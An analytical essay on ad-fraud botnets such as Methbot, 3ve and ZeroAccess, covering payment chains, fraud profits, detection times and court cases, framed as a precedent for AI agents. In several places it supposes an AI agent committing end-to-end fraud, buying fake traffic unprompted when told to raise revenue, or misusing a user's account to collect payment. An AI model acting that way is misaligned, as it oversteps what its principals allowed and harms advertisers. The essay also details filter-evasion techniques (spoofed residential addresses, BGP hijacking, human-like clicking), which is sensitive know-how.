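# What the history of ad-fraud botnets predicts about AI agents that exploit payment systems

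## How online advertising pays out, and how fraud collects the money

Advertising fraud means collecting money for showing ads to audiences that do not exist. Large-scale fraud relies on botnets, which are networks of machines that one operator controls remotely, usually after infecting them without their owners' knowledge. The machines open web pages or apps in the background, request ads and play or click them, and the advertisers' money goes to whoever poses as the owner of the page. Criminals have done this for about twenty years, and prosecutors, academics and security companies have documented much of it.

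That history is now useful for thinking about AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps using tools such as a browser, code and accounts. An agent might write articles or make videos, imitate the people who look at them, and operate the account that collects the payment. There is little direct experience to show how large such fraud could grow or whether anyone would notice. Ad-fraud botnets are the natural precedent because their operators had already replaced the customer with a machine and sold something the buyer could not inspect. An advertiser who pays for a thousand views never meets the viewers, and at a cent or so per view, nobody has much reason to check any particular one. The precedent applies less well to card payments, because a cardholder who spots a strange charge can dispute it and have the bank reverse it (a chargeback).

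### The path of one payment

Suppose a car maker wants people to watch a fifteen-second video. It gives a buying platform the video, a budget and a description of the viewers it wants. The buying platform is software that bids for advertising slots on behalf of many advertisers. A publisher, which can be anyone with a website, app or channel, lists its slots with a selling platform. An exchange connects the two sides and runs the auctions. *Display Advertising with Real-Time Bidding (RTB) and Behavioural Targeting* (Wang, Zhang and Yuan, 2017) dates the first exchanges to around 2005.

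When somebody opens the publisher's page, the selling platform sends a bid request, which offers one advertising slot at auction and gives some details of the page, the device and the person. Buying platforms reply with bids. The winner's video loads, and that single showing is called an impression. The auction usually takes less than 100 milliseconds. Wang and colleagues cite one buying platform that claimed to process 32 billion impressions a day, when the New York Stock Exchange traded about 12 billion shares a day. No person reviews individual purchases at that speed and volume.

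The money travels back along the same route. The car maker pays the buying platform, which keeps a fee and passes on the rest. The selling platform does the same, but the company it pays may be a reseller rather than the publisher. Google's *Authorized Digital Sellers*, a help page for users of its buying platform, distinguishes sellers who own a slot from those who resell it, and Digiday's *WTF is Sellers.json?* describes impressions that several vendors resell in turn. Some companies occupy more than one place in the chain. Google, for example, owns a buying platform and a network that sells slots on other publishers' pages. A court found that Google had illegally exploited its dominance of the advertising markets, but the judge declined in September 2026 to make it sell the network, according to Axios' *Google won't be forced to break up its ads business*.

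Advertisers pay for display and video ads mostly by CPM, the price of a thousand impressions. They pay for search ads mostly by CPC, the price of one click, so an ad that gets no clicks costs them nothing. *Characterizing Large-Scale Click Fraud in ZeroAccess* (Pearce, Dave and colleagues, 2014), a study of one very large botnet, gives the typical split when a search ad appears on another company's site: the search engine keeps 30% of the price and the publisher gets 70%. That publisher may have passed the ad on to a smaller one on private terms, and the smaller one may have done the same. The search engine often never learns that the last publisher exists, and nobody in the chain can see who receives what for a given click. Pearce and colleagues point out that this market suits criminals very well because it is rich, has few barriers to entry, and hides the money trail as a side effect of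 its normal working.

Even undetected fake clicks do not always bring in extra money. Search engines adjust what they charge for a publisher's clicks according to how often its visitors go on to buy something or sign up (a conversion). If a publisher sends 100 real visitors, ten of whom convert, and then adds 100 fake clicks, its conversion rate falls from 10% to 5%. Its price per click halves, so the 200 clicks earn the same as the 100 real ones would have earned alone. Real adjustments are less exact than in this example from Pearce and colleagues, but they work the same way. A fake click is worth more if the machine behind it can also pass for a customer who signs up or buys. The automatic clicking software in their study did nothing after reaching the advertiser's page, but a capable AI agent could fill in a sign-up form.

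### A thousand fake views at $13

A bid request offers ad space for sale, and advertisers pay only if it leads to a paid impression. An infected phone can send bid requests all day and earn nothing, because buyers may not bid, the video may fail to load, or a filter may discard the view before the advertiser is invoiced. If a botnet sent a billion bid requests a day and every one became a paid impression at $13 per thousand, advertisers would spend $13 million a day. If only one in a hundred did, they would spend $130,000, and the operator would receive part of that.

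The $13 figure comes from Methbot, an operation that the security company White Ops exposed in December 2016. According to AdExchanger's *white ops blows lid off 1 billion plus russian botnet*, it was the average CPM on the well-known sites that Methbot impersonated. Krebs on Security, a security news site, explained at the time that White Ops had multiplied that price by the number of fake impressions it estimated the operation could serve. Security Affairs' *MethBot advertising fraud campaign is making up to $5M Revenue per Day* then wrongly described the same figure, $13.04, as an "average payout", when it was the price advertisers paid at the top of the chain.

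The table estimates how much of the money spent on a thousand fake views might reach the bottom of the chain. It uses shares from the *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2025) by the Association of National Advertisers (ANA), an American trade body for companies that buy advertising. The benchmark found that 76.2% of spending reached the seller in the third quarter of 2025. The table also assumes two resellers, each keeping the 30% that is usual in search advertising, and one gigabyte of traffic through residential proxies, which are home internet connections that carry someone else's traffic so that it looks like a household's. *Explaining botnet* (Rijo, 2026) reports that access to one botnet of infected household devices sold for $13.64 per five gigabytes, or about $2.73 per gigabyte.

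| Step | Taken | Left of $13.00 |
|---|---|---|
| Buying platform's fee (6.0%) | $0.78 | $12.22 |
| Data for choosing viewers (2.7%) | $0.35 | $11.87 |
| Other charges (2.3%) | $0.30 | $11.57 |
| Selling platform's fee (12.8%) | $1.66 | $9.91 |
| First reseller (assumed 30%) | $2.97 | $6.94 |
| Second reseller (assumed 30%) | $2.08 | $4.86 |
| One gigabyte of residential proxy traffic (assumed) | $2.73 | $2.13 |

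On these assumptions, the operator keeps about $2 of the $13. The upper rows are based on measurements of a rather select group of 21 large advertisers, who shared their data and did most of their buying through private, invitation-only markets. The ANA figures also leave out agency and ad-serving fees. The fees they include have risen a little since. The *ANA Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026), released in August by Fiducia, which helps run the measurement, puts them at 27.2% of spending. That would leave the seller $9.46 instead of $9.91. The lower rows are guesses and could be wrong in either direction. An operator who infects machines himself doesn't rent proxies, and one who sells directly doesn't pay resellers, though he then has to deal with a selling platform under some name.

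PPC Land's *invalid traffic*, an explainer from an advertising news site, says that without filtering, a fake impression costs almost nothing and pays the full CPM. Ignoring fees, that is roughly true for an operator with his own botnet and a short chain. For somebody who rents everything, whether the fraud is profitable depends on the price of the slot. ANA found an average CPM of $16.91 on internet-connected televisions and $3.55 in the open market, where any buyer can bid. At $3.55, the chain in the table would leave the fraudster $1.33 to cover $2.73 of proxy traffic, which is why televisions and famous websites attract fraudsters.

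### What a fraudster has to supply

To collect advertising money a fraudster needs something to sell, an apparent audience for it, and an account that receives the payment.

Advertisers buy slots on web pages, and a fraudster can charge more for a slot by lying about where it is. In domain spoofing, the seller offers a slot on a worthless page as if it were on a well-known site. IAB's *Trustworthy Supply Chain adstxt* (2017), a presentation from the online advertising industry's trade body, lists these counterfeit slots among the common ways fraud makes money, along with buying and selling traffic and "made for ads" sites. Its remedy for spoofing was ads.txt, a public file on each publisher's website that names the companies allowed to sell its slots. A buyer who checks the file can detect an unauthorized seller claiming to offer space on a famous newspaper's site. The file does not stop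 fraudsters from selling slots on sites they own, such as made-for-advertising sites, whose thin content exists to carry advertisements. These sites are not necessarily fraudulent, since real people may visit them. Generative AI has made their content nearly free to produce. ANA (2026) reported in May that such sites had taken 1.1% of measured impressions or spending in the first quarter, up from between 0.4% and 0.6% through 2025, and named "AI slop" as an emerging subtype.

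Botnets provide the audience. Rijo describes how they work in three stages. First, malicious software gets onto devices through email attachments, doctored apps or, increasingly, installation at the factory. Each device then contacts a command server, the computer that controls the botnet, and waits for instructions. When they arrive, a hidden browser or modified app loads pages, requests advertisements and sometimes simulates clicks, while the owner goes on using the device as usual. A request from an infected television in someone's home carries a household internet address, so it passes the checks that catch cruder bots running in data centres. Other criminals can also use the same television as a residential proxy.

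The advertising industry uses the term "invalid traffic" for visits, views and clicks that do not come from a genuine audience. The Media Rating Council, which sets American standards for audience measurement, divides it into two tiers. General invalid traffic can be found by routine checks against lists, and includes harmless visitors such as the crawlers that index pages for search engines. Sophisticated invalid traffic, which includes traffic from hijacked household devices, takes advanced analysis, several corroborating signals and human intervention to identify, according to PPC Land. A reported rate of invalid traffic therefore depends on what the filters could recognise. Fiducia gives a rate of 0.1% of spending for the second quarter of 2026, which could mean either that these advertisers bought very little fraud or that their filters missed some.

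The account that receives the money gets the least attention in technical reports and may be the hardest part of the fraud. Engadget's *Large-scale ad fraud ring is stealing millions of dollars a day* (2016) said nobody knew how Methbot's operators got their money, since the advertising networks presumably wanted bank and contact details before they paid. Pearce and colleagues write that collecting the proceeds is a criminal business's single point of vulnerability and also gives investigators a way to trace it. Resellers make collection easier, because a fraudster can sell fake visitors to a middleman who mixes them with real ones and holds a respectable account further up the chain.

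That option also lets the slot, the audience and the account belong to different people, who each take a share of the proceeds. In end-to-end fraud, one operator supplies the product, simulates customer demand for it with machine-generated views, plays, clicks or purchases, and collects the payment. An AI agent that can do all three needs fewer accomplices and keeps more of the thirteen dollars.

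### How long before anyone notices

"Undetected for two years" can mean several things, so it helps to separate three measures, each counted from an operation's first fraudulent income. Time to notice ends when an outsider first sees the operation's traffic, time to exposure ends when somebody describes it publicly, and time to stop ends when the income does. If an operation starts earning in January, a security company spots odd traffic in June and publishes the following March, and police end the income by seizing the servers that May, the times are five, fourteen and sixteen months.

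Traffic counts as seen even if the analyst who logged it had no idea of its size or purpose. The order of events can also vary, since an operator may quit before anyone writes about him. Outsiders seldom know when the first money arrived, and if they date the start from the earliest traffic they recorded, all three times come out too short. Averages leave out operations that nobody ever noticed, because there are no times recorded for them.

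### With and without a human behind it

Ad fraud could involve AI in two ways. In AI-assisted fraud, a criminal uses AI to write the pages and steer the fake visitors, but picks the target and keeps the money himself. In autonomous fraud, an AI system acts without any person ordering or directing the fraud. Some cases are hard to classify. If a company asks an agent to raise its website's revenue and the agent buys fake visitors unprompted, the company set the goal and received the money but did not choose the fraud.

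The question about scale and detection covers both, but the botnet record applies to one better than the other. The people who ran botnets had bank accounts, travel plans and partners who could testify. An AI system has no legal identity, so to collect a payment it would have to misuse its user's account, open one under a false name or persuade somebody to lend one. The evidence about traffic and filters should apply fairly well to autonomous fraud, because an advertiser's filter receives the same data about a visit whoever is behind it. The evidence that arrests ended an operation applies much less.

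## Court records: Methbot and 3ve

In November 2018 American prosecutors charged eight men over two advertising frauds, Methbot and 3ve (pronounced "Eve"). Outsiders can usually see only the traffic of such operations, but in these cases investigators also obtained the operators' messages, daily income records and bank transfers. The sum they could establish for Methbot was a small fraction of the estimate that had made it famous.

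Most of the detail comes from the *Indictment* (2018) in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York. An indictment contains only allegations, but a jury later convicted Methbot's leader, and two of the three men charged with running 3ve pleaded guilty. Several of the other defendants have never stood trial.

### How Methbot worked

Aleksandr Zhukov, a Russian living in Bulgaria, owned Media Methane, which posed as an advertising network, a middleman that finds websites to carry other companies' ads. Other networks paid it to put their ad tags on publishers' sites. An ad tag is a placeholder that calls up an ad when a page loads. From September 2014, Media Methane put the tags on pages that no person visited.

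Zhukov rented more than 2,000 servers in data centres in Dallas and Amsterdam, according to *Russian Cybercriminal Sentenced to 10 Years in Prison for Digital Advertising Fraud*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York. A server would load a page that was blank except for an ad space, and report that the page belonged to a well-known publisher. No one saw the winning ad, and the advertiser's money passed through the other networks to Media Methane. The group spoofed more than 6,000 publishers this way, from *The New York Times* to the *Staten Island Advance*. Zhukov found publishers to spoof by searching the web for lists of the most popular domains.

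Fraud filters look for signs of a human user, so the programmers built an automated browser that scrolled, moved a mouse, clicked a random number of times and stopped videos midway. Their messages show that they refined it by trial and error. In October 2014 one man asked a programmer to research more realistic mouse movements, and that work continued for the next year. According to another message, videos had to run for 60 to 90 seconds because advertisers often refused to pay for shorter views. In June 2015 Zhukov wanted some of the fake visitors to appear logged in to Facebook, and thought 40% or so would be right. Sophos' *9th Methbot suspect arrested in massive clickfraud ring* describes a complaint that the browser had made 300 clicks in an hour when it should have made 50 or 60.

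The servers' location was a bigger problem, since few people browse the web from a data centre. Zhukov leased more than 765,000 internet addresses, and his group filed false entries in the registers that advertising companies consult to see who uses an address. The entries made the addresses appear to belong to household customers of American internet providers. Prosecutors alleged that in May 2016 one of his associates asked a leasing company to relabel about 261,000 addresses, spreading them over more cities and assigning small towns only as many as their populations could plausibly use. Krebs on Security reported that White Ops, the security company that exposed Methbot, put the market value of the addresses at about $4 million.

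News reports called Methbot a botnet, but it didn't need to infect anyone's computer. Zhukov rented everything.

### Exposure, and a trial four years later

White Ops first saw Methbot's traffic in September 2015, a year after the fraud began, when the operation was still minor, according to AdExchanger. White Ops kept watching until October 2016, when the volume rose sharply. In AdExchanger's *Exchanges Downplay Methbot's Impact, But The Fallout Will Extend Into 2017*, an executive at the measurement company Telemetry says the company had filtered out Methbot's traffic since at least April 2016. Telemetry sent daily logs of the bad addresses to a major exchange that carried much of the traffic. The exchange replied that it couldn't block by address.

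Meanwhile, Zhukov was testing whether his traffic could pass the filters. On 16 October 2016 he found that one American security company did not flag his servers' signals, and he told a programmer that the scheme was "magnificent". On 10 December he offered a potential partner 20 to 50 million impressions a day that could pass several companies' filters.

Ten days later White Ops published its findings, along with the addresses and the spoofed domains, so that any buyer could stop paying. RFE/RL's *In U.S. Trial Of Alleged Hacker, Signs Of Larger Russian Cybercrimes* reports that Webzilla, which had hosted some of the servers, cancelled the account that month and kept the hard drives as evidence, according to a lawyer for the company. Methbot ended after about 27 months, without an arrest. White Ops' chief executive had predicted that it would not recover, because its large stock of forged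 household addresses had taken years to build.

Bulgarian police arrested Zhukov at his flat in Varna on 6 November 2018, nearly two years after the income stopped. He chose to go to trial, which is rare in such cases. The four men charged as members of his company were still at large when the trial opened. According to The Record's *Self-described "king of fraud" is convicted for role in Methbot scam*, Zhukov said he had built artificial intelligence tools for an "absolutely legal" advertising business. In May 2021 a jury in Brooklyn convicted him on all four counts of fraud and money laundering. That November the judge sentenced him to ten years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $3.8 million. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the judgment in *United States v. Zhukov* (2023).

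### 3ve's three parts

Sergey Ovsyannikov, from Kazakhstan, had bought fake traffic from Zhukov's group and advised it on getting past filters. In December 2015 he and two partners began another fraud, which continued for nearly two years after Methbot ended and became part of what investigators called 3ve. Google and White Ops' *The Hunt for 3ve* (2018) describes 3ve as three connected operations that ran on different infrastructure.

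In 3ve.1, browsers ran in a few data centres, as Methbot's had, but their traffic went out through other people's IP addresses. Some of these addresses belonged to computers infected with malware called Boaxxe, though apparently fewer than 5,000 machines carried it. The operators hijacked far more addresses, between 200,000 and 500,000 at any time. Networks on the internet use the Border Gateway Protocol to announce which addresses they carry, and other networks mostly accept these announcements without checking them. From March 2017 the operators announced blocks of unused addresses in the names of defunct networks. When buyers began blocking those networks, the operators used the names of working ones, so that blocking a whole network would also block its real customers.

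The Kovter botnet powered 3ve.2, which produced most of 3ve's traffic. It spread through online ads that tricked people into installing fake updates for their browser or video player. About 700,000 infected Windows computers were generating fraudulent traffic at any one time. The indictment gives a higher figure, 1.7 million, for the infected machines that Ovsyannikov and others reached at one time. Every few minutes, an infected computer requested a task, and its hidden browser then loaded a counterfeit page containing a video ad and some links. To keep owners from noticing, the operators' software blocked cryptocurrency-mining scripts found on some web pages, which could have made the computer hot and noisy. It also blocked the code that White Ops used to measure visits.

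The crudest part was 3ve.3, which ran in data centres and disguised its traffic with 15,000 to 20,000 IP addresses from other data centres. It was the easiest part to detect, but data centres have much faster connections than home computers, and when buyers blocked one, the operators moved to another.

At its peak, 3ve controlled over a million IP addresses and sent at least 3 billion bid requests a day through more than 60,000 seller accounts.

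Publishing a list of addresses had ended Methbot, but a list for 3ve would have quickly gone out of date because about a third of Kovter's addresses changed every four weeks. Internet providers routinely reassign household addresses, and newly infected machines replaced ones that owners had cleaned. Ovsyannikov's group also wrote a program to check whether security companies had flagged a machine's address, and ran it on 9.7 million addresses in about four months. He told others not to send traffic from a flagged machine to any selling platform that used the company that had flagged it. They could presumably still earn money from that machine on platforms that used other security companies.

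### Watching without being seen

Google and White Ops first came across 3ve while assessing the damage from Methbot, and it looked like an ordinary small botnet. They began to investigate it together when its traffic surged in 2017. At first the malware wouldn't run on their computers, because it checked for signs of a security analyst's machine before doing anything. It also committed fraud only in certain places and on certain internet providers. Researchers at the security companies Proofpoint and Malwarebytes helped them work out what it was checking for.

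The investigators decided that blocking 3ve piece by piece would only prompt its operators to rebuild, so they let the operators believe that nobody had noticed. They secretly formed a working group with security researchers and some fifteen other large companies, and spent months mapping the servers and tracing the money. In the meantime, Google protected its own customers and credited advertisers, according to *Industry collaboration leads to takedown of the "3ve" ad fraud operation* (Bjorke, 2018). The fraud continued. In May 2018, an infected computer at a business in Blue Point, New York, loaded an ad for a nonprofit hospital a few miles away, an incident that prosecutors later listed in the indictment.

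Malaysian police arrested Ovsyannikov in Kuala Lumpur on 22 October 2018. He tried to contact his partners, who then deleted their email and cloud storage. The technical takedown followed. *Two International Cybercriminal Rings Dismantled and Eight Defendants Indicted*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, lists 31 domains that the FBI seized and 89 servers that it searched. The FBI and its partners sinkholed the domains, so infected computers calling in for instructions reached the investigators' servers instead. Within 18 hours of the start of the takedown, bid requests from the Kovter part of 3ve had fallen almost to zero.

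That November, Estonian police arrested Yevgeniy Timchenko, who had handled logistics for Ovsyannikov. Both men pleaded guilty in September 2019. The court had sentenced them by May 2022, but the third partner, Aleksandr Isaev, was still at large, according to *United States Recovers Over $15 Million from Swiss Bank Accounts*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York.

Prosecutors dated Ovsyannikov's scheme from December 2015 to October 2018, a little under three years. The public heard about it in November 2018, but Google and White Ops had known of 3ve for well over a year and had deliberately kept quiet. The time to public exposure therefore overstates how long 3ve stayed hidden from the people looking for it.

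### ads.txt and the unauthorised sellers

Both groups made money by selling ad space on sites they had no connection to. When Methbot came to light, buyers had no standard way to check whether a seller had the right to offer that space. White Ops' chief executive told AdExchanger that nobody was surprised to see an unfamiliar network selling space on a famous site, because so many middlemen did so legitimately.

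In 2017, the industry introduced ads.txt, a public list of a publisher's authorised sellers, both direct sellers and resellers. The list does not show whether a visitor is human, but if buyers reject unlisted sellers, a spoofer cannot sell to them even with a perfect imitation of a human visitor.

Google and White Ops checked 3ve's bid requests from early 2018 against publishers' lists of authorised sellers. Unauthorised sellers made 80.3% of the offers, authorised resellers 11%, and authorised direct sellers 8.6%. If every company had refused unauthorised offers, 3ve would have lost four fifths of what it had to sell.

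However, the files already existed when 3ve was making those offers, and they protected only buyers who checked them. The percentages also count offers rather than sales. If careful buyers were already turning down unauthorised sellers, the authorised fifth of offers would have earned more than a fifth of the money. The white paper doesn't explain how that fifth came about. Some of it may have come from real websites, which have authorised sellers for their ad slots, because 3ve also sent its machines to such sites, apparently to sell the visits to the sites' owners.

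### How much Methbot took

White Ops said that Methbot cost advertisers $3 million to $5 million a day. The court case established just over $7 million in total, or roughly $8,500 a day over the life of the scheme. The daily figures differ by a factor of several hundred, partly because they count different things.

| Figure | Dollars a day | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| White Ops' estimate, December 2016 | 3 million to 5 million | Fake impressions multiplied by the usual price on the spoofed sites |
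| Industry guess, December 2016 | 25,000 to 250,000 | Likely losses, from figures that people in the trade supplied |
| Operators' own records, one day in October 2016 | 56,000 | Revenue of Zhukov's group |
| Court case, averaged over 27 months | about 8,500 | Advertisers' payments that investigators linked to Methbot |

White Ops had observed 200 to 300 million impressions a day that it believed were fake. At $13 per thousand, that comes to between $2.6 million and $3.9 million a day. Reaching the top of White Ops's published range would take nearly 400 million impressions a day. The calculation assumes advertisers bought every impression at full price.

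Advertising companies disputed the estimate within days. AppNexus, a large exchange, said it had handled less than $500 of transactions from the addresses on White Ops' list. Index Exchange found 14 impressions in its December logs. DataXu, a buying platform, put its exposure at about $700 a day. All three had an interest in a low figure, and each could see only its own business. The head of Index Exchange suspected that smaller exchanges had carried the traffic. A co-founder of AppNexus then asked people who were "actually writing checks" for their figures, and their answers produced the range of $25,000 to $250,000. Mike Zaneis, who ran the industry's anti-fraud body, said there was "not a chance" that the loss was millions of dollars a day. Zac (2017) quotes him with approval in *Was Methbot's Financial Impact Grossly Exaggerated?*, a post on the blog of Protected Media, which says it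 had thought the estimate too high from the start.

White Ops' chief executive replied that its critics were missing the point. The company had released its data so that everyone could measure their own exposure, and buyers still had time to withhold a lot of the money because payments clear long after the ads run.

The indictment settled part of the argument by citing the online control panel where Zhukov's group tracked its income. On one day in October 2016, the panel showed 442 million bid requests, 16 million impressions and a little over $56,000 in revenue. Fewer than 4% of the bid requests had led to an impression. The middle of White Ops' range was about 16 times too high for that day, and it looks more like a count of bid requests than of impressions. Price explains most of the remaining gap, because the group earned $3.50 per thousand impressions instead of $13. Some of that difference,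 however, went to the companies above the group in the chain and was still a loss to advertisers.

For sentencing, the judge put the loss at $7.6 million, which is probably too low. The figure came from Google's calculation of what advertisers had paid for ads sent to the addresses on White Ops' list. That list had about 570,000 addresses, but prosecutors eventually counted more than 765,000. If Google could see only purchases made through its own systems, the figure also leaves out sales elsewhere. The judge did not need an exact total, because the law required only a reasonable estimate and the sentence depended on whether the loss exceeded $3.5 million.

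Zhukov's share of the money also suggests that advertisers lost more than $7.6 million. According to prosecutors, he kept 75% of the proceeds and made more than $4.8 million, so the group took in at least $6.4 million. If advertisers had paid only $7.6 million, all the companies in between would have shared about a sixth of it, which seems too little. At the fees ANA measured in 2025, and with one reseller taking 30%, advertisers would have paid about $12 million for the group to receive that much. Those fees may not fit 2016, but the result is consistent with the $10 million to $30 million that RFE/RL attributes to "some accounts".

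On the same assumptions, the October day shown on the control panel cost advertisers about $105,000. That is within the range the industry guessed, about 12 times the court's average and about a thirtieth of White Ops' lowest figure. The court's average is low partly because it includes the long period when Methbot was small. Volume may have grown by December, when Zhukov was offering up to 50 million impressions a day, but he may have exaggerated to make a sale. Methbot's operators may never have received some of the revenue shown on the panel, because White Ops published before the last invoices would have fallen due.

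### The $29 million from 3ve

3ve's takings got less attention than Methbot's, but the documented sum is four times as large. Ovsyannikov and his partners received more than $29 million between January 2016 and May 2017, an average of about $56,000 a day for 17 months. Methbot's panel showed the same amount for a single day near its peak.

According to the indictment, the $29 million is what the defendants received, although prosecutors' press releases describe it as what businesses paid. Advertisers must therefore have paid more, perhaps over $50 million if intermediaries took the same share as in the Methbot calculation. The $29 million also excludes the scheme's last 17 months. It covers only one branch of 3ve.2, a branch investigators called Template A after the design of its counterfeit pages, and none of 3ve.1 or 3ve.3. Doubling it to allow for the missing months would be a mistake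 because Google and others were filtering the traffic and refunding advertisers during much of that time.

An advertising network could take months to pay for fake traffic. In December 2016 an employee of one network sent Ovsyannikov a list of publishers' domains where ads sold well, and asked him for more traffic. The next day Timchenko added ten of the domains to a list headed "New companies for spoofing". The network paid more than $340,000 the following March and labelled it "December revenue". A fraud that buyers detect within a few weeks may therefore earn very little, if somebody acts before the invoice is due.

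The delay did not prevent the advertisers' losses in this case, but investigators found some of the money still in the bank. Switzerland handed over $15.1 million of it in 2022, about half of the documented revenue.

### Evidence from the operators who were caught

Traffic data can show that a visitor is a machine, but not who profits or whether they meant to deceive anyone. At Zhukov's trial, an FBI computer scientist testified that nearly all the addresses she found on his drive matched White Ops' list, and a White Ops employee testified that the addresses on that list produced machine-like signals. Invoices, contracts and wire transfers connected specific payments to the scheme. Zhukov argued that some customers had knowingly bought non-human traffic, for instance to raise their sites' ratings. The judge did not believe his testimony and found almost no other evidence for this claim. The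 messages also date the start of the fraud to 2014, a year earlier than White Ops' traffic records would suggest.

Much of this evidence survived by luck. After White Ops published its report, members of the group deleted more than 120,000 emails and wiped the project-management site where they planned the work. Investigators still had the hard drives that the hosting company said it had saved, and years of chat logs on the computer they seized in Varna. The logs included conversations with Sergey Denisoff, whom American police later arrested as the ninth suspect. He told investigators that his network had earned $10 million to $12 million between 2012 and 2016, mostly from video traffic, but he did not say how much of that traffic was fake.

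The court records cover only some of the people involved. A spokesman for the prosecutors told SearchSecurity that at least four more people had helped with Methbot and were never charged. The 2018 indictment also charged no one over 3ve.1, although the FBI disrupted its Boaxxe botnet. Police made the three arrests of 2018 in Malaysia, Bulgaria and Estonia, which were willing to hand suspects over to the United States. The courts have no financial records for operators who stayed in Russia or were never identified, so nobody knows whether they earned more or less than Zhukov and Ovsyannikov.

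## Measurements from inside botnets: ZeroAccess, TDL4 and DNSChanger

Researchers can study a botnet without knowing who runs it. They can infect their own computers in a laboratory, register domain names that the malware contacts, or persuade an advertising company to share its click records. These methods let them count machines and clicks while the fraud is still going on. To convert those counts to dollars, they also have to estimate what each click cost and how many clicks anyone paid for. Two published figures for ZeroAccess differ by a factor of nine.

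### Clickbot.A's twenty clicks

The Clickbot.A botnet grew from about 100 computers in mid-May 2006 to more than 100,000 a month later. Its operator had built websites that posed as small search engines and had applied by hand for accounts with larger search engines, which carried ads from companies such as Google and shared the revenue. About every fifteen minutes, each infected computer ran a search on one of the fake sites and picked a link, but clicked it only if the command server approved. The server limited each internet address to twenty clicks in total so that no address would stand out.

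Daswani and Stoppelman, in *The Anatomy of Clickbot.A* (2007), could describe these rules exactly because the operator had left a copy of the server's source code where anyone could download it. They worked at Google, which marked the clicks as invalid, and they calculated the most that the attack could have cost through Google's ads. They assumed that one link in ten led to a page with Google ads, that the software clicked one of those ads half the time, and that a click cost 50 cents:

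100,000 machines × 20 clicks × 0.1 × 0.5 × $0.50 = $50,000

That is 50 cents per infected computer, and they noted that the true price and chance of clicking a Google ad were both lower. An operator this cautious earns little from any one search engine, so he needs accounts with many of them. By 2011 the work had become more specialised. In *What's Clicking What?*, Miller, Pearce and colleagues (2011) analysed two later botnets, Fiesta and 7cy, and found that the criminals divided the work among themselves and used software that imitated the timing of human visitors.

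### ZeroAccess: hidden clicks and hijacked searches

ZeroAccess appeared in 2009 and at first made money by frightening people into buying fake antivirus software. In 2011 its operators switched to mining bitcoin and clicking ads. By August 2013 they controlled an estimated 1.9 million infected computers, and Microsoft (2013) found more than 800,000 active on any given day.

Police can stop a simple botnet by seizing its command server. ZeroAccess was harder to stop because it was a peer-to-peer network, in which each infected computer kept a list of others and exchanged software with them directly. The operators could release a new program at one point in the network and let it spread from machine to machine. But the clicking programs were easier to disrupt because they took their instructions from ordinary central servers.

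Pearce and colleagues studied two of these programs. One, the auto-clicking module, opened a real browser in a hidden window, loaded a publisher's page, found the ad and clicked it. Once the advertiser's page had loaded, it closed the window and moved on to the next publisher. It worked quickly and used about 50 megabytes of data an hour on one machine, enough for an attentive owner to notice.

The other module, which the researchers named Serpent, redirected clicks by the computer's owner instead of simulating a visitor. When the owner typed a query into a search engine, Serpent sent a copy to its server, which returned links to related ads. The results page looked normal, but clicking any result took the owner to an advertiser's site. To the advertising network, the click came from a real person with a browsing history, who had apparently searched on some small publisher's site and clicked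 an ad there.

Serpent may have been an attempt to get around smart pricing, the search engines' practice of paying less for clicks from publishers whose visitors seldom buy. Hijacking real people gets around it to the extent that they go on to buy. The publisher in the earlier example had 100 real visitors, ten of whom bought something, and gained nothing by adding 100 automatic clicks. If the extra clicks come from hijacked people instead, and ten of them also buy, his conversion rate stays at 10% and he gets the full price for all 200 clicks. If only three of them buy, his rate falls to 6.5%, and the 200 clicks earn as much as 130 at full price.

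### Using the disruption as an experiment

On 5 December 2013 Microsoft and Europol cut off the servers that instructed the clicking modules. According to the BBC's *Microsoft disrupts ZeroAccess web fraud botnet*, Microsoft had permission to block traffic between computers in the US and 18 internet addresses, and it took control of 49 domains.

The disruption gave Pearce and colleagues an experiment they could not have run themselves. A large advertising network had given them nine days of click records from around that date, showing how many clicks each seller of traffic had sent each hour and from which blocks of 256 internet addresses. The researchers compared those blocks with a map that covered only about 60% of the ZeroAccess network. If a seller depended on ZeroAccess, many of its clicks should have come from infected blocks and then stopped within an hour of the disruption.

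Several sellers did lose nearly all their clicks in that hour, but honest sellers' traffic can also collapse suddenly, for instance when an advertiser's budget runs out. A standard statistical test flagged many sellers even when the researchers compared two ordinary days. Within hours, the botnet's operators sent out a new auto-clicking module with new server addresses, and some of the sellers that had lost their clicks began receiving them again, which gave the researchers another signal. About 2,000 sellers looked suspicious on some combination of these signs. The researchers inspected each one by hand and kept the 54 they were sure about.

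Serpent had not defeated smart pricing for those 54 sellers. Their conversion rates were as low as a third of those in a random sample of similar sellers, and the advertising network had discounted their clicks accordingly. Doubling Serpent's share of a seller's traffic was associated with a conversion rate only about 28% higher, because people who had been trying to reach another site seldom bought anything. Serpent may still have been worthwhile, since clicks by real people are much harder to filter out, but smart pricing reduces the payment without anyone having to identify fake visitors.

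### One million clicks a day, or 140 million

The 54 sellers sent a little over 100,000 clicks a day. Pearce and colleagues doubled that to allow for suspicious sellers they had left out, many of which sent too few clicks to judge individually. They then multiplied by five to account for other advertising networks, because only 367 of the 1,766 Serpent clicks they had traced passed through their partner's network. The result was about a million clicks a day. Their partner said such clicks cost advertisers 10 to 30 cents each after the discount, so at the lowest price the loss was about $100,000 a day.

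Only a tenth of that rests on clicks the researchers could confidently attribute to ZeroAccess. *Ad Networks a Digital Paradise for Cyber-Criminals, Researchers Find* (Lemos, 2014) credits the whole million to the 54 sellers, which makes the estimate look much firmer than it is. The factor of five is particularly weak because it comes from a small set of shopping searches and from Serpent alone, and nobody knew whether the auto-clicking module used the same mix of networks. But the estimate uses the lowest price in the range, and at 30 cents a click the loss would be $300,000 a day.

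The researchers noted that the security company Sophos had reached a similar figure, up to $2.7 million a month. This supports their estimate only slightly, because Sophos was estimating what the botnet could earn. It had also published its figure more than a year earlier, when the botnet had about a million active machines, according to SiliconANGLE's *ZeroAccess Botnet Commands One Million Zombie Army* (2012).

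The press also carried a figure of $900,000 a day, from another security company, Kindsight. Dark Reading's *2.2 million infected with fraudulent ad-click botnet's malware, new report finds* says that this came from 140 million clicks a day. The two estimates disagree even more than their totals suggest:

| Estimate | Clicks a day | Implied price per click | Dollars a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearce and colleagues | 1 million | 10 cents | 100,000 |
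| Kindsight | 140 million | 0.6 cents | 900,000 |

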